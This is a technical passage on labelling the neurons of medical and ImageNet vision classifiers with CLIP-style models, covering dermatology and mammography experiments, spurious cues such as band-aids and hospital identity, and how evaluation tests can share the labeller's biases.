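In a photograph of a skin lesion, the signs of disease are mostly textures, colours and borders. Their names, such as "blue-white veil" and "irregular pigment network", are probably rare in web captions. Many of the photographs also show rulers, plasters or hairs, which have everyday names. A labeller trained on web data is therefore likely to name the ruler before the sign of disease.

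*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well general CLIP models match skin lesions with words. For each picture, the models chose among descriptions of the possible diagnoses. Averaged over five collections of pictures, OpenAI's CLIP scored 35.9% and OpenCLIP 36.1%, both below the 37.9% expected from guessing. On the collection with seven diagnoses, OpenAI's CLIP was right only 3.6% of the time, against 14.3% for guessing, so it must have systematically preferred wrong answers.

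The models' picture vectors contained much more information than these scores suggest. Simple classifiers trained on the vectors reached 76.8% for OpenAI's CLIP and 81.2% for OpenCLIP. The vectors encoded many differences between lesions, but the models had not learned which medical terms describe them.

Generative models can have a similar problem. Bouanani and colleagues used InternVL models for everyday photographs but switched to GPT-5.2 for skin lesions, because the InternVL models tended to give the lesions generic, non-medical labels.

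### A CLIP model for skin lesions

Yang and colleagues also built a specialist model, WhyLesion-CLIP, by training OpenCLIP further on 56,590 pictures from ISIC, a public archive of skin images. The pictures had no captions, so GPT-4V wrote a report on each one and GPT-4 extracted short phrases from the reports, producing 438,000 pairs of pictures and phrases. WhyLesion-CLIP outperformed the other CLIP models they tested, both at matching pictures with diagnoses and as a basis for simple classifiers. But its medical vocabulary comes from GPT-4V, a general vision-language model, so it may have learned that model's mistakes and omissions.

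Bouanani and colleagues used WhyLesion-CLIP as both the labeller and the target network. They labelled 64 of its sparse autoencoder features, using about 25,000 magnified photographs of skin from ISIC as probe images. They added GPT-5.2's labels to a concept set of eight diagnoses. They had no image generator for skin lesions, so they used only the correlation measure, with DermLIP, another dermatology model, in place of SigLIP. The table gives the correlations as percentages.

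| Method | Diagnoses only | Plus labels from top-activating images | Plus labels from contrastive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, γ = 0.5 | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, γ = 1 | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |

The contrastive prompts made more difference here than with everyday photographs. Averaged over the five rows, the correlation rose from 16.5 to 18.3 with the ordinary labels and to 21.7 with the contrastive ones. Skin lesion pictures share so many features that a model probably has to be shown which ones to ignore.

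The half-strength projection has the highest score, but its 2.4-point lead over CLIP-Dissect is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points because there were only 64 features.

### Why full subtraction failed

In this experiment, the top-activating and contrastive images had an average similarity of 0.96. For a pair with this similarity, the vector p of the top-activating image is

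p = 0.96 · n + 0.28 · u

where n is the vector of the contrastive image and u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Full subtraction removes the part along n and leaves only 0.28 · u. This remainder should include whatever activates the feature, but it also includes incidental differences between the two photographs. Half subtraction leaves 0.48 · n + 0.28 · u, which keeps some of the shared content. A label such as "dense scalp hairs" needs this content, because both pictures may show a scalp.

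With the contrastive labels, the correlation stayed between 23.6 and 25.3 for γ from 0.4 to 0.9, then dropped to 21.6 with full subtraction. With only the eight diagnoses as labels, it was highest at the weakest subtraction tested. The paired pictures may often have shared a diagnosis. Subtraction would then have removed that diagnosis, and none of the eight labels would have described what was left.

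For one feature, several methods chose the label "trichoscopic close-up", which refers to examining hair and scalp under magnification. The contrastive images were close-ups of the same kind, so the technique could not explain the activations. Only the projection chose a visible sign, "longitudinal nail streaks". If the images do show nails, "trichoscopic" also refers to the wrong technique.

Another feature's top-activating images all contained hair. With the ordinary labels, every method assigned it "hair shafts present". With the contrastive labels, SemanticLens and the projection assigned it "dense scalp hairs", while CLIP-Dissect assigned it an unrelated label. Bouanani and colleagues say that medical experts still need to assess whether such labels are useful.

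### Scale bars, band-aids and red skin

Dreyer and colleagues used WhyLesion-CLIP to label a separate VGG-16 network trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin conditions. They based their concept set on the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to check for asymmetry, irregular borders, varied colour, large diameter and change over time. They added signs of other conditions, and things that should not affect a diagnosis, such as rulers, hairs and ink marks.

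SemanticLens found neurons for valid signs, including blue-white veil and irregular streaks. It labelled three others "measurement scale bar", "blue coloured band-aid" and "red skin". The network relied strongly on band-aids and red skin as evidence against melanoma. It relied on scale bars slightly more as evidence for melanoma than against it. The test set contained no melanomas with band-aids or red skin, so both may have been reliable clues in the training pictures too.

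The researchers tried two ways of using the labels to correct the network. They first removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, choosing those with labels for irrelevant things. Separately, they used the labelled neurons' top-activating images to find training pictures that contained the artefacts, removed those pictures and retrained the network. During retraining, they also pasted artefacts onto random pictures so that the network would learn to ignore them.

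Both methods slightly improved accuracy on pictures without artefacts, from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanoma. The researchers then added rulers, band-aids or a red tint to clean test pictures. The pruned network was still highly sensitive to these artefacts, and the red tint lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced this sensitivity.

This test changes the pictures and measures the network's outputs directly, so it supports the labels without relying on WhyLesion-CLIP. But it also shows that neurons other than the labelled ones were involved. These may respond weakly to redness along with something else, or they may be redness detectors that the labeller described differently. The labels were more useful for finding problematic training pictures than for identifying every neuron that had learned from them.

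### Mammo-CLIP Dissect

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski et al., 2025) adapts CLIP-Dissect to mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Its labeller is Mammo-CLIP, which other researchers trained on two collections. One contains 25,355 mammograms with radiology reports from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The other, VinDr-Mammo, has 20,000 mammograms without reports, so Mammo-CLIP's developers used templates to turn the recorded findings into text.

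The concept set has 763 entries. Two radiologists helped compile the 369 mammography terms, which cover parts of the breast, findings, interpretations and recommended follow-up. The other 394 are everyday words for objects, materials, colours and natural things.

The researchers labelled neurons in three layers of each of several networks. One was trained only on ImageNet, and another was Mammo-CLIP's own image encoder. They also trained four versions of that encoder further, to classify breast density, cancer, masses or suspicious calcifications, which are calcium deposits that appear as bright spots.

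For Mammo-CLIP's encoder, 240 of the mammography terms (65%) and 58 of the everyday words (15%) matched at least one neuron well enough to count as learned. The labels for the ImageNet network included "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet".

This contrast doesn't show how much the specialist labeller helped, because the target network changed along with the labeller. The labeller for the ImageNet network combined that network with a text encoder trained on medical writing. The paper doesn't describe training the two together on pictures and captions, and without such training the similarity between their vectors would mean little, so "Shih-Tzu" may be an almost arbitrary label. In the other case, Mammo-CLIP was used to label its own image encoder, which would tend to raise the scores.

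General CLIP appears only in an additional experiment that uses ImageNet photographs as the probe images. The labels shifted towards everyday words, but everyday photographs would probably have this effect with any labeller. A direct comparison would use CLIP and Mammo-CLIP to label the same network with the same mammograms and concept set, and ask radiologists to judge the labels without knowing which model chose them.

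### Labels that share a keyword

A specialist labeller can identify the right general finding but add details that the picture can't support. For one neuron, the five best-matching concepts all contained the word "calcification", and all five top-activating images showed calcifications. A radiologist confirmed three of the concepts in the images. A fourth, "secretory calcification", was absent. The fifth, "stable calcification", can't be judged from a single picture, because it means the deposit has not changed over time.

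Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that the model may respond mainly to the keyword. This resembles the choice of "elephant tree" for an elephant feature. Mammo-CLIP's training on template text may contribute, since templates built from recorded findings are unlikely to distinguish many types of calcification.

Another neuron matched four concepts that mention implants, including "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms can't show. Four of its five top-activating images contained implants. But half of the 84 probe images did too, so five random images would include at least four with implants about 18% of the time.

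The concept set contributes to these errors because it includes terms that no single mammogram can confirm. Medical texts contain many such terms. Yang and colleagues had two medical students rate concepts drawn from medical sources. The concepts averaged 3.7 to 3.9 out of 4 for relevance to diagnosis, but only 2.7 to 3.3 for whether a picture could confirm them.

Keyword matching also complicates the comparison between Mammo-CLIP's encoder and the version trained further on suspicious calcifications, even though Mammo-CLIP labelled both. The further-trained version matched seven types of calcification that the original did not, several of them benign, but lost "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer. The researchers warn that the change may only reflect a stronger response to calcifications in general, rather than the shift towards harmless ones that a literal reading of the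 labels would suggest.

The missing labels are ambiguous too. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers listed 54 mammography terms that Mammo-CLIP's encoder had apparently not learned. Twenty-four of these belong to ultrasound or MRI, so their absence is reassuring. Six concern architectural distortion, a subtle but clinically important change in breast structure. The researchers suggest that the network had too few examples to learn it. But the labeller had the same training, so it may instead have failed to connect the sign with its name.

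### Hospitals and skin tone

Specialist training data is small and narrow compared with CLIP's 400 million pairs. *MM-Skin* (2025) collects 11,039 skin images from textbooks, of which only 1,039 are magnified photographs of the kind used in the experiments above. *Derm1M* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with just over a million pairs covering 390 skin conditions, drawn from videos, medical forums, articles, teaching materials and public datasets. It is still almost 400 times smaller than CLIP's dataset.

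Small collections make it easier for a model to learn something other than disease. WhyLesion-CLIP's training converged quickly, and Yang and colleagues suspect the model may have learned to tell patients apart instead of focusing on their diseases.

They also tested how well classifiers built on WhyLesion-CLIP perform when the hospital is a misleading clue. The pictures came from two hospitals, one in Barcelona and one in Vienna. In the training pictures, all benign lesions came from one hospital and all malignant lesions from the other. The test pictures reversed this. A second experiment did the same with light and dark skin instead of the two hospitals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three classifiers. Guessing would score 50%.

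| Information given to the classifier | Hospital, same pairing | Hospital, reversed | Skin colour, same pairing | Skin colour, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture vectors | 100.0 | 27.1 | 90.8 | 65.8 |
| Similarity to descriptive phrases | 100.0 | 8.6 | 86.9 | 78.9 |
| Scores from trained concept detectors | 88.2 | 77.5 | 89.2 | 75.8 |

The second row matters most for neuron labelling, because CLIP-based labelling methods use the same kind of similarity score. The phrases were meant to describe lesions, but their scores together indicated the hospital so clearly that the classifier was almost always wrong after the reversal. "Irregular border" might therefore score higher on one hospital's pictures for reasons unrelated to the borders. A labelling method could then give the name of a disease sign to a neuron that detects how that hospital takes photographs, as in the hypothetical chest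 X-ray network with its "lung opacity" neuron.

This classifier selected its phrases using the misleading training pictures, so it may have favoured phrases that revealed the hospital. The hospitals may differ in their patients as well as their equipment, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. A mammography labeller could similarly learn differences between scanners, but Salahuddin and colleagues' comparisons did not vary the scanner.

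A possible remedy comes from the third classifier, which used a separate detector for each of 150 medical concepts. Each detector was trained on pictures with and without its concept, as identified from their captions. Replacing the detectors with CLIP similarities lowered the method's overall score on skin lesions from 78.2 to 73.4. A labelling method could also use such detectors, but each needs enough captioned pictures of its concept, and rare conditions may have too few.

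Skin colour affected the phrase scores less than the hospital did. But the experiment's "dark" group covered types III to V on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I for the lightest skin to VI for the darkest, so the results don't cover the darkest skin. *DermDiff* (2025) notes that ISIC's records don't include skin tone, so Yang and colleagues had to rely on annotations from other researchers. One collection designed for diversity has only 656 pictures in three groups of skin tones. That may be enough to check whether a neuron's label still fits its activations on darker skin, but probably not to train a labeller.

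Independent checks are also difficult because the models and experiments share a data source. WhyLesion-CLIP was trained on ISIC images, and both skin experiments used ISIC for their probe images. DermDiff's image generator for skin conditions could make it possible to test labels on generated images, but its training data also includes ISIC.

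## Tests that share the labeller's blind spots

Researchers usually check neuron descriptions with one of a few standard tests. Each can detect some wrong labels, but many use the same vocabulary, pictures or kind of model as the labeller. A test that shares the labeller's weakness can give a biased label a good score.

### Output neurons with known names

The final layer of a classifier is the only one where researchers know the right name for each neuron in advance. CLIP-Dissect's 95% accuracy on ResNet-50 was measured on this layer, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the candidate names.

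The 95% score shows that the method can match pictures to the right category, but it can't reveal a bias towards objects. Nearly all the classes are animals, plants or things, and the list has no separate words for colours or textures. Because "stripes" isn't one of the options, the score would be the same even if CLIP gave "stripes" a probability of zero on every picture.

Oikarinen and Weng ran a similar test on a scene classifier with the vocabulary of Broden, which does include colours and textures. Of the 267 output neurons whose class names were in that vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% correctly and Network Dissection 44%. But the right answer was always a scene, so the test would not penalise a labeller for never choosing a colour or texture.

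Another of their tests covers the layer before the output. For each picture, they find the neuron that contributes most to the network's prediction and pick the class name closest in meaning to that neuron's description. The chosen name matched the picture's class 10.3% of the time with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Suppose the neuron that contributes most to the class "zebra" actually detects stripes. The wrong label "zebra" would give the right class, while the correct label "stripes" might give "tiger", so the test would score the biased label higher.

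### Asking people whether a label fits

Oikarinen and Weng also had crowd workers rate CLIP-Dissect's labels for up to 200 neurons in each of five layers of two networks. Three people compared each label with the neuron's ten top-activating images and rated the match from 1 to 5. The labels averaged 3.57, clearly better than the 2.61 for words chosen at random, but even the random words averaged close to the middle of the scale.

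Average ratings were highest in conv1, the first layer, at 3.83 for one network and 3.90 for the other, compared with 3.33 to 3.71 in later layers. Many conv1 labels are plain colours and probably correct. But in another network's conv1, CLIP-Dissect labelled a probable stripe detector "zebra", and this test would not have caught that mistake. If all ten pictures show zebras, "zebra" and "stripes" both match them perfectly, so a rater could correctly give both labels a 5.

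### Asking about more than the top images

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that such ratings ignore weaker activations and don't show whether other pictures that fit the label activate the neuron. Their study drew on the whole ImageNet validation set. Raters received a label and 15 pictures at a time, and selected those that contained the concept. The score was the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations.

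Correlating a neuron's activations with people's labels can expose the mistake of describing a stripe detector as "zebra". Suppose the detector is fully active on 100 of 1,000 pictures and inactive on the rest, and 20 of the 100 show zebras. If people mark every picture correctly, the correlation with the activations is 1 for "stripes" but 0.43 for "zebra", because the neuron is also active on 80 striped pictures without a zebra.

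Marking every picture for every label would cost far too much, so Oikarinen and colleagues used 90 pictures and two raters per label, at a cost of 72 cents. To choose the pictures, they used SigLIP, the relative of CLIP that also serves as a labeller:

probability of choosing picture x ∝ |a(x) · s(x) + 0.001|

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation and s(x) is SigLIP's score for the presence of the concept, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The study then weights the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. In principle this removes the distortion, but 90 pictures is a small sample. If SigLIP gives striped shirts an average score for "stripes", s(x) is close to zero and the shirts will rarely be among the 90. The estimate for the correct label then depends on a few heavily weighted pictures.

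SigLIP can also affect the conclusions drawn from the raters' answers. In a trial, raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so the study combines their answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. A "yes" from one rater multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and a "yes" from both multiplies them by about 45. One version of the analysis takes the prior from SigLIP, with a minimum of 0.1%, and another uses a prior of 1% for every picture.

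A model's blind spot can largely cancel the judgement of the people who were supposed to check it. Suppose both raters say that a shirt is striped. If SigLIP's prior is 50%, the final probability is 98%. If SigLIP misses the stripes and its prior is 0.1%, the final probability is only 4%. With the fixed prior, the final probability is 31%.

Oikarinen and colleagues report the results with both priors. They also found that choosing pictures by activation alone, without SigLIP, worked less well than their method but much better than choosing at random. Using this selection method with the fixed prior would give a human test that doesn't depend on a vision-language model.

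### Predicting activations from the label

The correlation measure from the earlier comparisons is cheaper because SigLIP, instead of the raters, estimates how well the label fits each picture. It covers the whole range of activations and thousands of pictures, so it can in principle show that the label "zebra" is too narrow.

It can do so only if SigLIP recognises stripes on other things. If SigLIP finds every zebra in the same 1,000 pictures but detects stripes in only 15 of the 100 striped ones, the correlation for "stripes" falls from 1 to 0.37 while "zebra" stays at 0.43, so the wrong label scores higher. If the labeller misses stripes in the same pictures, the test will seem to confirm the labeller's choice.

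The table compares this test with the human study for neurons in the last block of ResNet-50. SigLIP's influence decreases from left to right, although SigLIP helped choose the pictures in both human-study columns. Linear Explanations used SigLIP as its labeller and was limited to one concept per neuron. INVERT chooses among class names and broader categories, using the dataset's own labels instead of a vision-language model.

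| Method | SigLIP alone | People, SigLIP's prior | People, fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.211 | 0.178 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.182 | 0.150 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.122 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but its lead over Describe-and-Dissect shrank from 0.088 to 0.021 as SigLIP's influence decreased. Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place to second, though its narrow lead over CLIP-Dissect in the last column may be due to chance, since the human averages have standard errors of about 0.01.

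Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the SigLIP test is reliable because it ranks the methods in much the same order as people do. Their results for a vision transformer support this, since all three versions ranked the five methods in the same order. But both networks were ImageNet classifiers, and the study covered only late layers, where many neurons respond to objects. Agreement on those neurons doesn't show that the test is reliable for labels that describe stripes or backgrounds.

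Using CLIP instead of SigLIP to make the predictions is only a partial safeguard, because both models learned from web captions and may miss the same things.

### Generating pictures of the label

*CoSy* tests a label by using an image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, to generate 50 pictures from it. The benchmark then runs these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the target network and compares the neuron's activations on the two sets.

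Its main score, AUC (area under the curve), is the share of all possible pairs of one control picture and one generated picture in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. A second score is the difference between the average activations for generated and control pictures, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

Suppose a stripe detector has activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 on four control pictures. With three generated pictures per label, each label has 12 pairs of one generated and one control picture. The activations in this table are invented.

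| Label | Activations on generated pictures | AUC | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "teapot" | 0.15, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "zebra" | 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.92 | 2.3 |
| "stripes" | 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.00 | 4.2 |

The test easily rejects "teapot". It also scores "stripes" above "zebra", but a researcher would learn this only by testing both. If the labeller proposes only "zebra", that label's score of 0.92 looks like a success.

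The comparison also depends on the image generator drawing stripes well. *CoSy* acknowledges that image generators can struggle with abstract concepts such as "white objects". MILAN often gives labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", and its average AUC was at most 0.65 on each of the six networks in the main comparison. Some of these labels are probably too vague, but others may be correct descriptions that the generator couldn't draw, and a low score doesn't distinguish between the two.

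The standard prompt for networks trained on ImageNet is "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]". This works well for objects such as a submarine or a coffee mug, but poorly for a neuron that responds to white backgrounds, since a close-up leaves little room for a background. For scene networks, the benchmark uses "photo of [concept]" instead.

CLIP influenced the choice of prompt. The developers generated pictures of 50 ImageNet classes and used a CLIP model to measure how similar they were to real photographs of the same classes. With Stable Diffusion XL, the close-up prompt scored 0.72, "photo of" scored 0.71 and "a painting of" scored 0.64. On two measures that don't use CLIP, the close-up prompt was no better than "photo of". The comparison included no textures or colours, so it doesn't show how well the generator draws them.

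The generator, Stable Diffusion XL, also uses CLIP, converting prompts into vectors with two CLIP text encoders. If those encoders represent the name of a texture poorly, the pictures may depict the texture poorly, and a CLIP-based labeller may also handle the same word poorly.

The benchmark can still detect problems that ratings miss. It gave lower scores to the early layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, most clearly on the scaled difference. In the crowd study's two other networks, people rated CLIP-Dissect's labels about as highly in layer1 as in layer4. Both results could be right, because the ratings cover only a neuron's top images. But poor drawings of simple patterns could also lower the benchmark's scores for early layers.

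### LINE and the generator it shares with its test

LINE searches for labels much as *CoSy* tests them. It begins with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A language model proposes a new label based on the scores so far. Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of that label, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more label that summarises the best three, and LINE returns the label with the highest score.

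LINE uses the target network to score generated pictures, rather than using CLIP to match words with the neuron's pictures, so a labeller's bias towards "zebra" over "stripes" can't enter at that step. But the search starts from class names, and a concept that the generator draws badly will rank too low. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge both problems. On average, the language model supplied the final label for only 25% of neurons, and the rest kept a class name.

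LINE has an advantage on this benchmark because the two work similarly. LINE chooses labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron, and the benchmark scores those labels on new pictures from the same generator. To measure the effect of sharing a generator, Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the search with a different one, FLUX. LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still above the 0.84 of the best competing method, CLIP-Dissect. The shared generator therefore explains only a small part of LINE's lead. Even with FLUX, though, LINE still has the advantage of choosing labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron.

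For this reason they also used the SigLIP test, which needs no generated pictures. LINE's average correlation was about twice CLIP-Dissect's, so its labels also predict activations on real photographs better. But Describe-and-Dissect's rank differed between the two tests. It came last of the four methods on AUC but second on correlation, where it beat LINE on both scene networks. A software error affected its results on the vision transformers, but that error can't explain its success on the scene networks.

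The new labels that LINE produces also matter less on real photographs. When Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only the best class name from the start of the search, average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.90 and the correlation fell by only 4%. Most of the gain from the search may therefore be specific to generated pictures.

A further check on real photographs used an image editor to remove whatever the label named. Removing a volcano or a steam train lowered the corresponding neuron's activation to nearly zero. This is good evidence that something in the removed area mattered, but removing a zebra also removes its stripes, so a stripe detector's activation would fall too and the test would seem to support the label "zebra". To separate the two labels, the editor would have to turn the zebra into a plain white horse, or keep the stripes and change the animal. The editor also sometimes failed to remove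 the object or changed other parts of the picture, so people still had to inspect the results.

### Labels that are stable but wrong

Resampling tests whether a label depends on which probe images are used. After their 100 runs, Yan and colleagues collected each neuron's most frequent labels into a set until they accounted for at least 95 of the runs. The set contains one word if the neuron's label is stable and several if it is not.

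On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and more abstract labels than Network Dissection, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". Neither word names anything a picture directly shows, though both might appear in captions of certain kinds of pictures. Network Dissection's labels were more concrete and more stable, possibly because it uses the location of the activation. CLIP-Dissect sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for neuron 89.

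These results show that resampling can reveal doubtful labels. If a stripe detector is labelled "zebra" in 60 runs and "stripes" in 40, the set contains both words, so a researcher knows to look more closely. But if CLIP's bias is strong enough to produce "zebra" in 97 runs, the set contains only "zebra".

Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. They assume that this concept is among the candidates and that its true similarity to the neuron exceeds every other candidate's by at least some margin, Δ. For several common measures of similarity, the chance of a wrong label in one run is then at most

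|C| · exp(−Δ² · n / (4Q²))

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts, n is the number of probe images and Q is a constant that depends on the measure. With more images, this bound falls quickly. A biased labeller violates the second assumption. If it underrates stripes so much that "zebra" has the higher similarity even with unlimited pictures, the guarantee applies to "zebra".

### Neurons with known functions

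A more direct test is to build a neuron whose function is known and see whether the labeller can name it. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on such synthetic neurons, which they built with an object detector that accepts text prompts. Some respond to a single concept, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another is present. These neurons can test whether an agent discovers that a neuron has two functions. But the detector, like the labeller, learned to connect words with pictures. A synthetic neuron for "stripes" responds to whatever the detector identifies as stripes, and the detector may miss the same patterns as the labeller.

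Simple colours and patterns don't need a detector. A synthetic neuron for blue could use the red, green and blue values R, G and B of each pixel:

activation = average over all pixels of max(0, B − max(R, G))

A neuron for stripes could use a filter that responds to alternating light and dark bands. One for white backgrounds could measure how much of the picture's border is nearly white. These neurons would match the clearest failures of CLIP-Dissect in ResNet-152, but we would know for certain what they respond to.

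The choice of probe images still matters. For the blue neuron, the researcher should add blue cars, walls and clothes until most of the top-activating images show no water. If the labeller still answers "underwater", the choice of images no longer explains the mistake. Running the same test on neurons for objects would show whether the labeller mostly gives colours and textures the names of objects and rarely does the reverse.

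Textures such as wood grain are harder to define with a formula. A researcher could instead train a network to classify photographs that people have sorted by texture, with many different objects for each texture. The output neurons would have names such as "striped" and "dotted". This is the usual test on output neurons, except that every right answer is an attribute. The concept set should also include the names of the objects in the photographs, so that the labeller can make the mistake of naming the object instead of the texture.

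### Two labellers on the same neuron

Synthetic neurons measure how often a labeller goes wrong, but they don't show which labels of a real network are wrong. Comparing labellers with different training can help find the wrong labels. For example, CLIP-Dissect labelled neuron 90 in layer1 of ResNet-50 "snorkeling", MILAN described it as green and blue objects, and Network Dissection labelled it "veined".

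The disagreement is a reason to examine the neuron more closely, but it doesn't show which label is right. To find out, a researcher can choose photographs that fit only one of the labels and run them through the target network. The table shows the activation to expect if each label is correct.

| Photograph | "snorkeling" | "veined" | "green and blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkeler, in black and white | High | Low | Low |
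| Dry brown leaf with clear veins | Low | High | Low |
| Smooth turquoise car | Low | Low | High |

If people choose the photographs, this step doesn't involve a vision-language model. The test needs several photographs of each kind, because any single photograph could activate the neuron for another reason. If both the leaves and the cars produce high activations, "veined" and "green and blue" each describe part of what the neuron detects.
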